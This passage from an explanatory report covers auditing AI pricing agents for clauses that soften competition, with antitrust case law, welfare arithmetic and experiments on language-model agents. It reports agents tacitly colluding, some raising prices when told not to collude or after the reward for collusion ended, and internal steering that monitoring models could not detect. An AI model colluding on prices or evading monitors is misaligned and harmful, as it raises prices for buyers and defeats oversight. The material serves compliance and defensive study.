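5. Would something milder achieve it?

The markup index doesn't show how much buyers lose, so the auditor should also calculate the loss in money. If each agent's reward in the two-agent market includes half its rival's profit, the price rises from 40 to 46. Buyers then lose 684 per period, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give up. The firms together gain 288, so the net loss to buyers and firms combined is 396.

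**Market coverage.** *Most-favored-nation clauses in commercial contracts* (Gürkaynak, Güner and colleagues, 2015) proposes presuming these clauses legal when both buyer and seller have small market shares, unless similar clauses cover much of the market. When the German competition authority examined the hotel booking site HRS, it also counted the clauses of Booking.com and Expedia, and found that the three sites' clauses together covered nearly 90% of the market. Auditors should count vendors' default settings in the same way, because a default in a repricing tool used by a hundred small shops can affect most of the market even though each shop may have no market power individually.

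The average price may not show who a clause harms, because it can hide large differences between groups, as it did when the firms in the two-agent market had to charge captive customers the same price as everyone else. The clause may also harm suppliers, or shoppers on a platform that never asked for it.

The firm should show that the clause produces the claimed benefit in its own case. The hotel booking site HRS argued that without its parity clause, other sellers would profit from its investments without paying for them. Gürkaynak and colleagues report that the German competition authority accepted this argument in principle but rejected it for HRS, because most of its investments improved the site as a whole and would keep their value without the clause.

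A clause may have a real benefit that is too small to justify it. With a unit cost of $c$ and a reward for half the rival's profit, the price in the two-agent market is $40 + 0.6c$. If the clause also reduced costs, it would have to cut them from 10 to zero for buyers to pay no more than the 40 they pay without it. An auditor who gives the firms' profits the same weight as buyers' losses would accept a saving of 2.58 per unit, although buyers would still pay 44.45. EU law requires that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, which is closer to the stricter standard that buyers pay no more than they would without the clause.

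**Milder alternatives.** If a milder clause would serve the same purpose, the auditor doesn't have to weigh the benefit against the harm, which is usually the hardest part. For example, a firm worried about software errors could have a person approve any price cut of more than 20%, which would leave ordinary price cuts as fast as before. The British Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered milder alternatives when it investigated motor insurance. It accepted narrow parity clauses, which covered only the insurer's own website, but found that wide ones added little benefit. It also suggested that comparison sites might protect themselves from insurers in other ways, such as charging them differently.

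### The cost of false alarms and misses

Suppose an auditor tests twelve clauses, two of which soften competition. The test has an 80% chance of flagging each harmful clause and a 5% chance of flagging each harmless one. On average, it flags 1.6 harmful clauses and 0.5 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the flagged clauses are harmless.

Whether to remove a doubtful clause depends on how much would be lost by wrongly removing it and by wrongly keeping it. Suppose a clause certainly reduces each firm's unit cost from 10 to 9, but might also soften competition as much as a reward for half the rival's profit would. Buyers gain 80 per period if the clause doesn't soften competition and lose 619 if it does. An auditor who counts only buyers should therefore remove the clause if the chance that it softens competition is more than about one in nine. If the auditor also counts profits, the gain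 is 161 and the loss is 244, so the auditor should remove the clause only if that chance is above 40%.

The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued in 1984 that courts should worry more about wrongly condemning good conduct than about wrongly allowing harmful conduct. He reasoned that high prices attract new competitors, whereas a mistaken precedent can discourage useful conduct for decades. This is a reasonable argument for caution in court, but a weak one for a firm that audits its own agent and can quickly restore a clause it removed by mistake. New competitors also do less to lower prices if they buy the same software with the same defaults.

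### When softer competition is welcome

Some competition between agents is wasteful. Suppose two agents run fishing boats on the same lake and sell their catch at a fixed world price. If they catch $x_1$ and $x_2$ tonnes, each tonne earns $120 - x_1 - x_2$ after costs, because fish get harder to find as either boat catches more. If each agent maximizes its own earnings, both catch 40 tonnes and earn 1,600 each. If a clause made both stop at 30 tonnes, each would earn 1,800. Buyers would pay the same world price, and more fish would be left in the lake.

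Suppose the same two agents are sellers with no costs in a market where the price is $120 - x_1 - x_2$. Their best choices and profits are the same as on the lake. But when they cut output from 40 to 30 each, the price rises from 40 to 60, so buyers lose 1,400 and the sellers together gain 400.

An experiment that measures only the agents' payoffs cannot distinguish these two cases, so the auditor also has to ask who outside the group is harmed. The buyers are harmed in the market case, while nobody outside the group is harmed in the lake case.

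The same test applies to races. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If both halve their spending, each expects 37.50. If the firms were spending the money on faster cables to get their orders to an exchange slightly before each other's, most outsiders lose little from the cut. If they were spending it on discounts, customers lose the 25 that the two firms save in total, even though a price war can look wasteful to the firms fighting it.

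People outside the group can also be workers, suppliers or the seller in an auction. If advertisers' agents learn to bid less, the websites that sell the advertising space lose income. In mixed cases, such as delivery agents that avoid crowding the same roads but make customers wait longer, the auditor has to go back to the five questions and count what each group gains and loses.

Competitors can break the law by agreeing on a restriction even if they think it benefits the public. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A limit or charge on the use of a shared resource is safer if the resource's manager sets it, as a city does with a congestion charge.

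### Ethyl and independent decisions

A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, requires an agreement. A firm that independently decides to tell its agent to "always beat the cheapest rival by 1%" has not made an agreement with anyone.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't mention agreements. The Commission relied on it in its case against four makers of lead additives for petrol. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Pertschuk (1983) explained that the companies had followed the practices independently, but the practices had still significantly reduced competition. The Commission accepted that each practice had a legitimate business purpose, but proposed to condemn such practices if the market was prone to coordination, prices had been uncompetitive, and no benefit to competition outweighed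 the harm.

In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), usually called the Ethyl judgment, the Second Circuit set aside the Commission's order, partly because it found no substantial evidence that the challenged practices had significantly reduced competition. The court reasoned that Nalco, one of the smaller producers, had made more than 80% of its sales at a discount, and that Ethyl couldn't have adopted its most-favoured-nation clause to influence competitors because it was the only producer at the time.

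The court also set a minimum standard for future cases. Without at least a tacit agreement, the Commission must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. The judges were concerned that firms otherwise couldn't know what was legal, because each firm would have to predict how its competitors would react to its practices. The court considered that virtually impossible. Judge Lumbard agreed that the evidence was too weak, but would have left open how far the Commission's powers go.

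Most softening clauses would probably meet this standard, because a firm can easily give a business reason for matching a rival's price. The risk is greater if the firm's own audit shows that a clause raises rivals' prices and its managers write that they are keeping it for that reason, because those messages would be evidence of purpose.

Avoiding audits is also risky. In *Agentic AI*, a 2026 note from the law firm Linklaters, Prompers, Ford and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented its algorithm's behaviour. A firm is therefore better off testing its clauses and acting on the results.

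### RealPage and the new state laws

The government's case against RealPage was about landlords' alleged agreements to share private data and to use software that aligned their rents. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

Besides restricting data, the settlement regulates the software's settings. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) lets the software accept its own recommendations automatically only within limits the landlord has set. If recommendations can go above the market range the software displays, landlords must be able to let them go equally far below it. RealPage can't make it harder for landlords to reject a recommendation, or reward its staff for persuading them to accept one. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can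 extend that term.

RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing. Its lawyer, quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, said the settlement endorsed the legality of its product changes. Critics think the settlement allows too much, because the software can still use competitors' public rents. One, quoted in Common Dreams, said that fixing prices from public data "is still price fixing". In a July 2026 filing in the same case, the Department of Justice specified that information doesn't become nonpublic merely because seeing it requires a paid subscription.

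Other cases have continued. *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reported in October that a court had refused to dismiss the states' lawsuit. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that a federal court had also approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters. Neither outcome followed a trial, so neither establishes exactly when sharing pricing software is illegal.

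California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers more industries. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. Using or distributing one is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy or if somebody coerces another person to adopt its recommendations. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* notes that the competitor data need not be private and that courts will have to decide what counts as coercion.

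A clause that a firm writes for its own agent is therefore outside AB 325's main prohibitions. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* also notes that firms' own proprietary pricing tools are unaffected. But the law makes it easier to sue, because a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and doesn't have to rule out independent action, according to the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025). As a result, more cases may reach the stage where firms have to hand over their prompts and reward code.

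New York went further, but only for housing. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes the state's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, as the first state ban on setting rents with algorithms. The law applies to software that collects data from several owners, analyses it and recommends rents. It treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations as having made an unlawful agreement, so the state doesn't have to prove that landlords agreed among themselves.

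A federal judge in Manhattan has since blocked enforcement of part of the law while RealPage's challenge continues. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. New York has asked the court to reconsider, and Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that RealPage wants the ruling to stand. If RealPage's argument succeeds, it could also threaten other laws that restrict what pricing software may recommend.

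### The cases against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023. They allege that Amazon punishes sellers who charge less on other sites, for example by making their offers harder to buy. Such punishment would have much the same effect as a parity clause. They also allege that Amazon used an algorithm called Nessie to find products for which other shops would follow a price increase, and to raise Amazon's prices for those products. Amazon disputes the allegations and says it stopped using Nessie years ago.

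The claim about Nessie relies on section 5 and doesn't depend on an agreement with the other shops. It could therefore test the reasoning in the Ethyl judgment, which doesn't bind the Seattle court hearing the case. California's separate 2022 lawsuit is more conventional because it concerns Amazon's agreements with sellers and suppliers. The courts scheduled both trials for early 2027.

### Europe and official work on AI agents

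EU law also lets firms respond to their competitors on their own. The EU's Court of Justice has said they may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what competitors do or are likely to do. But the law prohibits agreements and concerted practices. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, even without a full agreement.

A default setting on a shared platform can become a concerted practice. In the Eturas case, a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. A firm should therefore not ignore an announcement that its pricing vendor is introducing a new default for all its clients.

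The EU has stricter rules for platform parity. Since 2022, clauses that stop sellers from charging less on competing platforms have not qualified for the general exemption for agreements between firms at different levels of a supply chain. Narrow clauses, which only stop sellers from charging less when they sell directly, can still qualify if neither firm's market share is above 30%. The Digital Markets Act bans both kinds for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. The European Commission designated Booking a gatekeeper in 2024. These rules apply to the platform's terms, so a seller can still tell its own agent to charge the same price everywhere.

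Prompers and colleagues quote the Commission's guidelines, which treat an algorithm much like an employee, so a firm can't escape liability by blaming its software. They also mention CMA research on AI agents that stresses the close connection between competition and consumer law, and a recent OECD report that discusses agents as a possible antitrust concern. They advise firms to keep logs, require a person to confirm risky actions, and train agents to treat antitrust compliance as a core objective.

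That advice is sensible, but an agent that obeys antitrust law can still charge 55 in the two-agent market, because tacit collusion isn't illegal in itself. An instruction to comply with the law therefore doesn't replace testing the other clauses.

### Should the law ban certain algorithms?

Some economists and legislators want to ban algorithms with particular properties without requiring proof of an agreement. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 banning pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing competitors. An early draft of AB 325, published by the California Legislature (2025), would have banned any pricing algorithm that used nonpublic competitor data or had been trained on it. Legislators dropped that ban, and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) interprets this as a sign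 they were wary of discouraging innovation.

Investigators can examine an algorithm in ways that they can't examine a manager's thoughts. A ban on a specific clause would also be easier to enforce than a ban on tacit collusion, because a court can order the firm to delete one line.

It is hard to decide what to ban, because agents that compete normally also react to their rivals' prices. A ban on reacting would stop firms from answering a price cut with one of their own. Musolff found that prices on Amazon generally fell when sellers switched on repricing tools, so a broad ban could easily raise prices. A ban on using competitors' private data is easier to justify, because firms don't need such data to compete.

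Certification would require a pricing agent to pass an approved test. The regret audit by Hartline and colleagues could serve as that test, despite the weaknesses already described. If only a few vendors could afford certification, more competitors might end up using the same software, which can align their prices.

Defenders of the current approach say that firms must be free to respond independently to what they see in the market. The Justice Department also says that competing companies "must make independent pricing decisions". The Ethyl judgment adds that firms need to know in advance what is legal. This last objection is weaker now than it was in 1984, because a firm can simulate how rivals would react to a clause, in some cases for a few hundred dollars. It still has some force, because the result can change with the rival's model or settings.

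A more cautious option is to let an authority order a firm to remove a particular clause once good evidence shows that the clause raises prices and that a milder one would do the same job. In his separate opinion in Ethyl, Judge Lumbard noted that section 5 might suit such cases because it leads only to orders about future conduct, not to criminal penalties or triple damages. A firm subject to a mistaken order would lose one line of its agent's objective, which is much less harmful than a mistaken conviction for price fixing.

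## Rewriting a clause and testing the new version

When a firm takes a softening clause out of its agent's objective, it has to decide what the agent should do instead. The easiest replacement is an instruction not to collude, which has had very different effects on different models.

### Telling agents not to collude

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested such an instruction on pairs of agents built on a small DeepSeek model. The agents competed in the logit market from the 2020 Q-learning study, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-profit price is 1.93. The researchers tested each prompt in 20 runs of 300 periods and repeated some of the prompts with GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model.

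| Prompt | Price, small DeepSeek model | Profit gain | Price, GPT-5.4 | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise long-run profit | 1.67 | 44% | 1.55 | 20% |
| The same, and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 19% | 1.47 | 0% |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 1% | 1.47 | 0% |
| Maximise long-run profit by colluding | 1.78 | 61% | not tested | not tested |

The small model charged more when the prompt forbade collusion than when it demanded it. But profit gain, the usual measure of collusion, fell from 44% to 19%, so anyone who looked only at profit would have thought the instruction worked.

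A higher price does not always bring a higher profit, because profit falls once the price passes the joint-profit level. In the two-agent market, each firm earns 1,800 at a price of 70, the same as at 40. If half the runs end at 40 and half at 70, the average price is 55 and the profit gain is zero. The DeepSeek agents' prices must also have varied widely, and some must have been high enough to drive many customers away, since two agents that always charged 1.90 would have had a profit gain of almost 100%.

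The 95% interval for the average price of 1.90 runs from about 1.72 to 2.08, and the fall in profit gain could be due to chance. The researchers think the extra text made the small model set prices less sensibly, and the results for GPT-5.4 support this.

Other capable models can overreact. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is 29% below the competitive level and barely above cost. Buyers would benefit, but the firm would lose most of its profit and probably soon delete the instruction. The instruction doesn't specify a competitive price, so the agent has to guess.

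A ban may also need enforcement. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared a ban written in the prompt with explicit sanctions in markets where agents chose quantities. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that the ban was unreliable in that comparison, while the sanctions worked.

The ICML researchers did get the small model to price competitively by changing its internal activity. They compared its activity at moments that led to higher and lower profits, then shifted it in the competitive direction while the model set prices, which lowered the average price to 1.49. Shifting it the other way raised the profit gain to 78%, and language models given the agents' written reasoning couldn't distinguish the two shifts. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a closed model doesn't have.

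### Changing the payoffs, the sellers or the platform

Garra compared a warning with two stronger measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the same logit market. The warning was that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.

| Measure | Price, long-run profit prompt | Markup index | Runs above the competitive price | Price, undercutting prompt |
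|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 |
| Charge for expected damages | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 |

The damages charge reduced the profit that each agent saw. It grew with the amount the agent had recently overcharged and with the chance that a regulator would notice. Garra didn't tell the agents about the charge and found no clear sign in their plans that they had worked it out.

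The two-agent market shows how strong this charge is. With Garra's settings, if both agents hold a price $p$ above 40 for a long time, each pays

$$\phi \times 1.5\,(p-40)(100-p)$$

per period. The chance of detection, $\phi$, is 0.02 up to a markup index of 0.2 and then rises by 0.08 for every further 0.1. At 55 the charge is 668, which leaves each firm 1,357, less than the 1,800 it would earn at 40. But at 43 the charge is only about 5, and the most profitable shared price is about 44. The charge therefore removes most of the overcharge and leaves a little. It also depends on somebody knowing the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula.

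The third seller was a simple program that drew its price at random from a narrow range around the old competitive price. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to 1.389, and they charged less than that. Some of the drop in prices is the ordinary effect of an extra competitor. But in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, adding a third patient language model raised prices, so a new seller seems to lower prices only if it doesn't join the others in keeping them high.

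Garra tested one model on a small budget. Seven runs per version are too few to rank the warning and the damages charge, whose markup indices differ by only 0.16.

Fines don't always lower prices. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another copy of the small DeepSeek model watched the market and fined the sellers about 4% of their profit. The average price fell only from 1.67 to 1.64, and with three sellers it rose from 1.55 to 1.63. The fines may have had little effect because the model that set them was instructed to keep them small.

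A firm can usually rewrite only its own agent's objective. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models the effect of one such change. $N$ sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, the cheapest seller takes every customer, and prices run from 0 to 1. At first, all the sellers use AI agents whose strategies form an equilibrium, in which the price may be as high as 1. Then one seller abandons its algorithm and sets prices by a no-regret rule instead.

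If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average price falls to at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N}.$$

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It falls as the number of sellers grows because a no-regret seller always captures a substantial share of the industry's total profit. In equilibrium, no seller can gain by switching strategies, and a median seller in a large market earns very little, so total profit after the switch must be small, and so must the price. If several sellers leave, the limit depends only on how many leave, and is 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

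The result is little reassurance in a market with two sellers. It also assumes that the remaining agents keep their old strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can recognise who has left and adapt, the price can stay high with any number of sellers.

**Steering customers to cheaper sellers.** A platform that makes price cuts more rewarding can weaken softening clauses without seeing anyone's objective. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that show a seller to more customers when it cuts its price. In theory, such rules can greatly help buyers, even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning agents, the gains sometimes required rules that considered past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. These rules stopped the agents from taking turns serving the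 market and splitting the profit.

Giving every sale to the cheapest seller may not be enough. The dashboard experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues used that rule, and many pairs of sellers still kept prices up by matching each other.

A platform can also use an algorithm to search for a good rule, as *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) did with reinforcement learning. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the platform commits to a display rule without knowing the sellers' costs, and the sellers then adapt to it. The paper also notes that hiding sellers reduces variety.

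Buyers can lose a lot from reduced variety. If a platform hides the more expensive seller in the two-agent market, some of that seller's customers switch and others buy nothing, so the remaining seller sells $150 - 1.5p$ units. At any given price, buyers lose a quarter of the benefit they get from the market. They gain from the rule only if it brings the price below 30.72 when both agents would otherwise have charged 40, or below 48.04 when both would have charged 55.

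### One audit from start to finish

Suppose firm 2 in the two-agent market gives its agent this objective: "Maximise profit; beat the lowest rival by 1%; never go below 45." The auditor marks the second clause because it refers to a rival, and the third because it sets a price floor that is above the competitive price of 40 and could take effect.

The auditor starts with a rival that maximises its own firm's profit and has learned how agent 2 reacts. This rival charges 54.50 and agent 2 charges 53.96, as in the earlier example of a 1% rule. The rival could also price below the floor, where agent 2 can't follow. Its best price there would be 41.25, but it would earn 1,953, slightly less than the 2,000 it earns at 54.50.

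If both firms use this objective, their agents undercut each other until the price reaches 45, which takes 20 cuts from a starting price of 55. Both logs contain only price cuts, but the final price is 5 above the competitive level. Without the floor, the agents would keep cutting to the unit cost of 10, if the instruction to maximise profit stopped them there.

To see which clause is responsible, the auditor tries all four combinations:

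| Clauses in agent 2's objective | Agent 2 and a rival that learns its rule | Two agents with the same clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Beating rule and floor | 53.96 and 54.50 | 45 |
| Beating rule only | 53.96 and 54.50 | 10 |
| Floor only | 45 and 41.25 | 45 |
| Neither | 40 and 40 | 40 |

An auditor who tested the agent only against a copy of itself would blame the floor and might even praise the beating rule. Both clauses have to be removed, because removing only the floor would leave prices near 54 against the learning rival, and removing only the beating rule would leave agent 2 at 45.

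The new objective is "Maximise this firm's own profit; never go below unit cost." The word "own" rules out giving weight to the rival's profit. "Unit cost" must exclude overheads such as rent. The new price floor of 10 never takes effect in normal trading, but it prevents a software error from causing sales at a loss.

The one-shot equilibrium is now 40. Compared with the prices against the learning rival, buyers gain 1,505 per period and the two firms together lose 448. Firm 2 bears 248 of that loss, so its managers may be reluctant to accept the change.

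The audit record can be short. The prices in this one come from the algebra, except for the two averages from learning agents, which are invented to illustrate possible retest results.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | Prices of 53.96 and 54.50 against a learning rival and 45 against a copy, compared with a competitive price of 40 |
| Test | Each clause on and off, against both kinds of rival |
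| Rewrite | Maximise this firm's own profit; never go below unit cost (10, checked against invoices) |
| Retest, one-shot pricing | 40 against both kinds of rival |
| Retest, patient learning agents | Average of 46 over 100 runs; 52 with the old objective |
| Still open | Whether retaliation keeps the price at 46 |
| Test again | After any change to the model, prompt, vendor's software or data feed, or if a rival starts pricing differently |

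If agent 2 runs on a language model, the retest also has to cover several wordings of the new objective. The auditor should clear the agent's notes before the retest. Cahyono found, in a task unrelated to pricing, that language-model agents kept colluding after the reward for it had stopped but behaved like new agents once their memory was gone.

The average price of 46 needs explaining, because no softening clause remains in the objective. Patient agents can still retaliate, and a weight of only 0.22 on the next period's profit is enough to sustain a price of 46. To check whether patience is the cause, the auditor can repeat the runs with agents that count only current profit. If the price stays at 46, the learning method is a more likely explanation.

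Slowing the agents' reactions would be of limited help. If they reprice daily and give tomorrow's profit 0.95 times the weight of today's, the threat of retaliation can sustain a price of 55 unless retaliation takes at least 13 days, and a price of 46 unless it takes at least 30. An agent that waited a month before responding to a rival would also be slow to join in ordinary price competition.

Repricing speed can affect prices even without retaliation. If agent 2 reprices faster than its rival, as in Brown and MacKay's model of fast and slow firms, prices settle at 40.54 and 42.14, even though neither objective contains a term that softens competition.

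### How a repair can fail

**The clause moves into a default.** Suppose firm 2's repricing tool matches the lowest price whenever a client leaves that setting blank. When firm 2 deletes the 1% rule, the tool matches prices by default, and the rival learns to charge 55 instead of 54.50 even though the prompt no longer contains a term that softens competition.

Vendors may have reasons to prefer such defaults. Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a platform that takes a commission on sales benefits from higher prices, and that an independent vendor is more likely to keep clients who earn more. The auditor should therefore run the retest on the software the firm will use, and compare all its settings before and after the change. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that any later change to the prompt or model should void a certificate.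 A firm can likewise treat its own audit as void after such a change.

**Two clauses can be harmless alone and harmful together.** Suppose both agents in the two-agent market have these two limits:

- Cut the price by at most 2% a day, and raise it by at most 10%.
- Ignore any price change smaller than 3%.

The first limit protects against software errors and the second avoids pointless changes. Suppose both firms' unit costs rise from 10 to 25 for a month. The agents raise their prices from 40 to 44 and then to 48.40, where they stop because the next increase would be less than 3%. When costs fall back to 10, each agent's target price falls to 42.10. The first limit reduces the cut to 2%, and the second then discards it as too small. Both prices stay at 48.40 until somebody notices.

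With only the first limit, prices would be back near 40 within two weeks, and with only the second, they would settle at 40.53. The order of the two limits in the code also matters. If the software checks the size of the change before shrinking it, the cut goes through and the problem disappears.

Testing every pair of clauses takes a lot of work, so a sensible place to start is pairing clauses that can push a price up with clauses that can stop it from coming down. Hillenbrand and colleagues' data support this choice. The researchers scored how low each seller's rule tended to price, and found that a high starting price mattered more when neither rule tended to price low. By their estimates, an increase of 1 in the lower of the two starting prices went with an average price 0.23 higher when at least one rule always charged the minimum, and about 0.60 higher when both rules priced halfway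 between the minimum and the maximum on average. These are correlations, because the sellers chose their own rules, but they fit the way the two kinds of clause work.

**Rivals can change their own objectives.** Once agent 2 maximises only its own firm's profit, firm 1 can gain by giving agent 1 the old 1% rule. After agent 2 learns how agent 1 reacts, the old prices return with the firms' places swapped, and firm 1 earns 2,048 instead of 1,800. Agent 2 then charges the highest price in the market, even though it has the objective that the auditor recommended.

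The retest should include rivals that use the clauses the firm has just removed. After launch, the firm can check whether its rival's price starts to follow the firm's almost one for one.

Firm 2 could prevent the increase by having its agent treat the rival's price as fixed, but its profit would fall from 2,000 to 1,784, so it has little reason to do this voluntarily. Asking firm 1 to drop the rule would mean discussing pricing policy with a competitor, which carries its own legal risks. But a platform whose repricing tool both firms use can test the two objectives against each other and change the setting for both.
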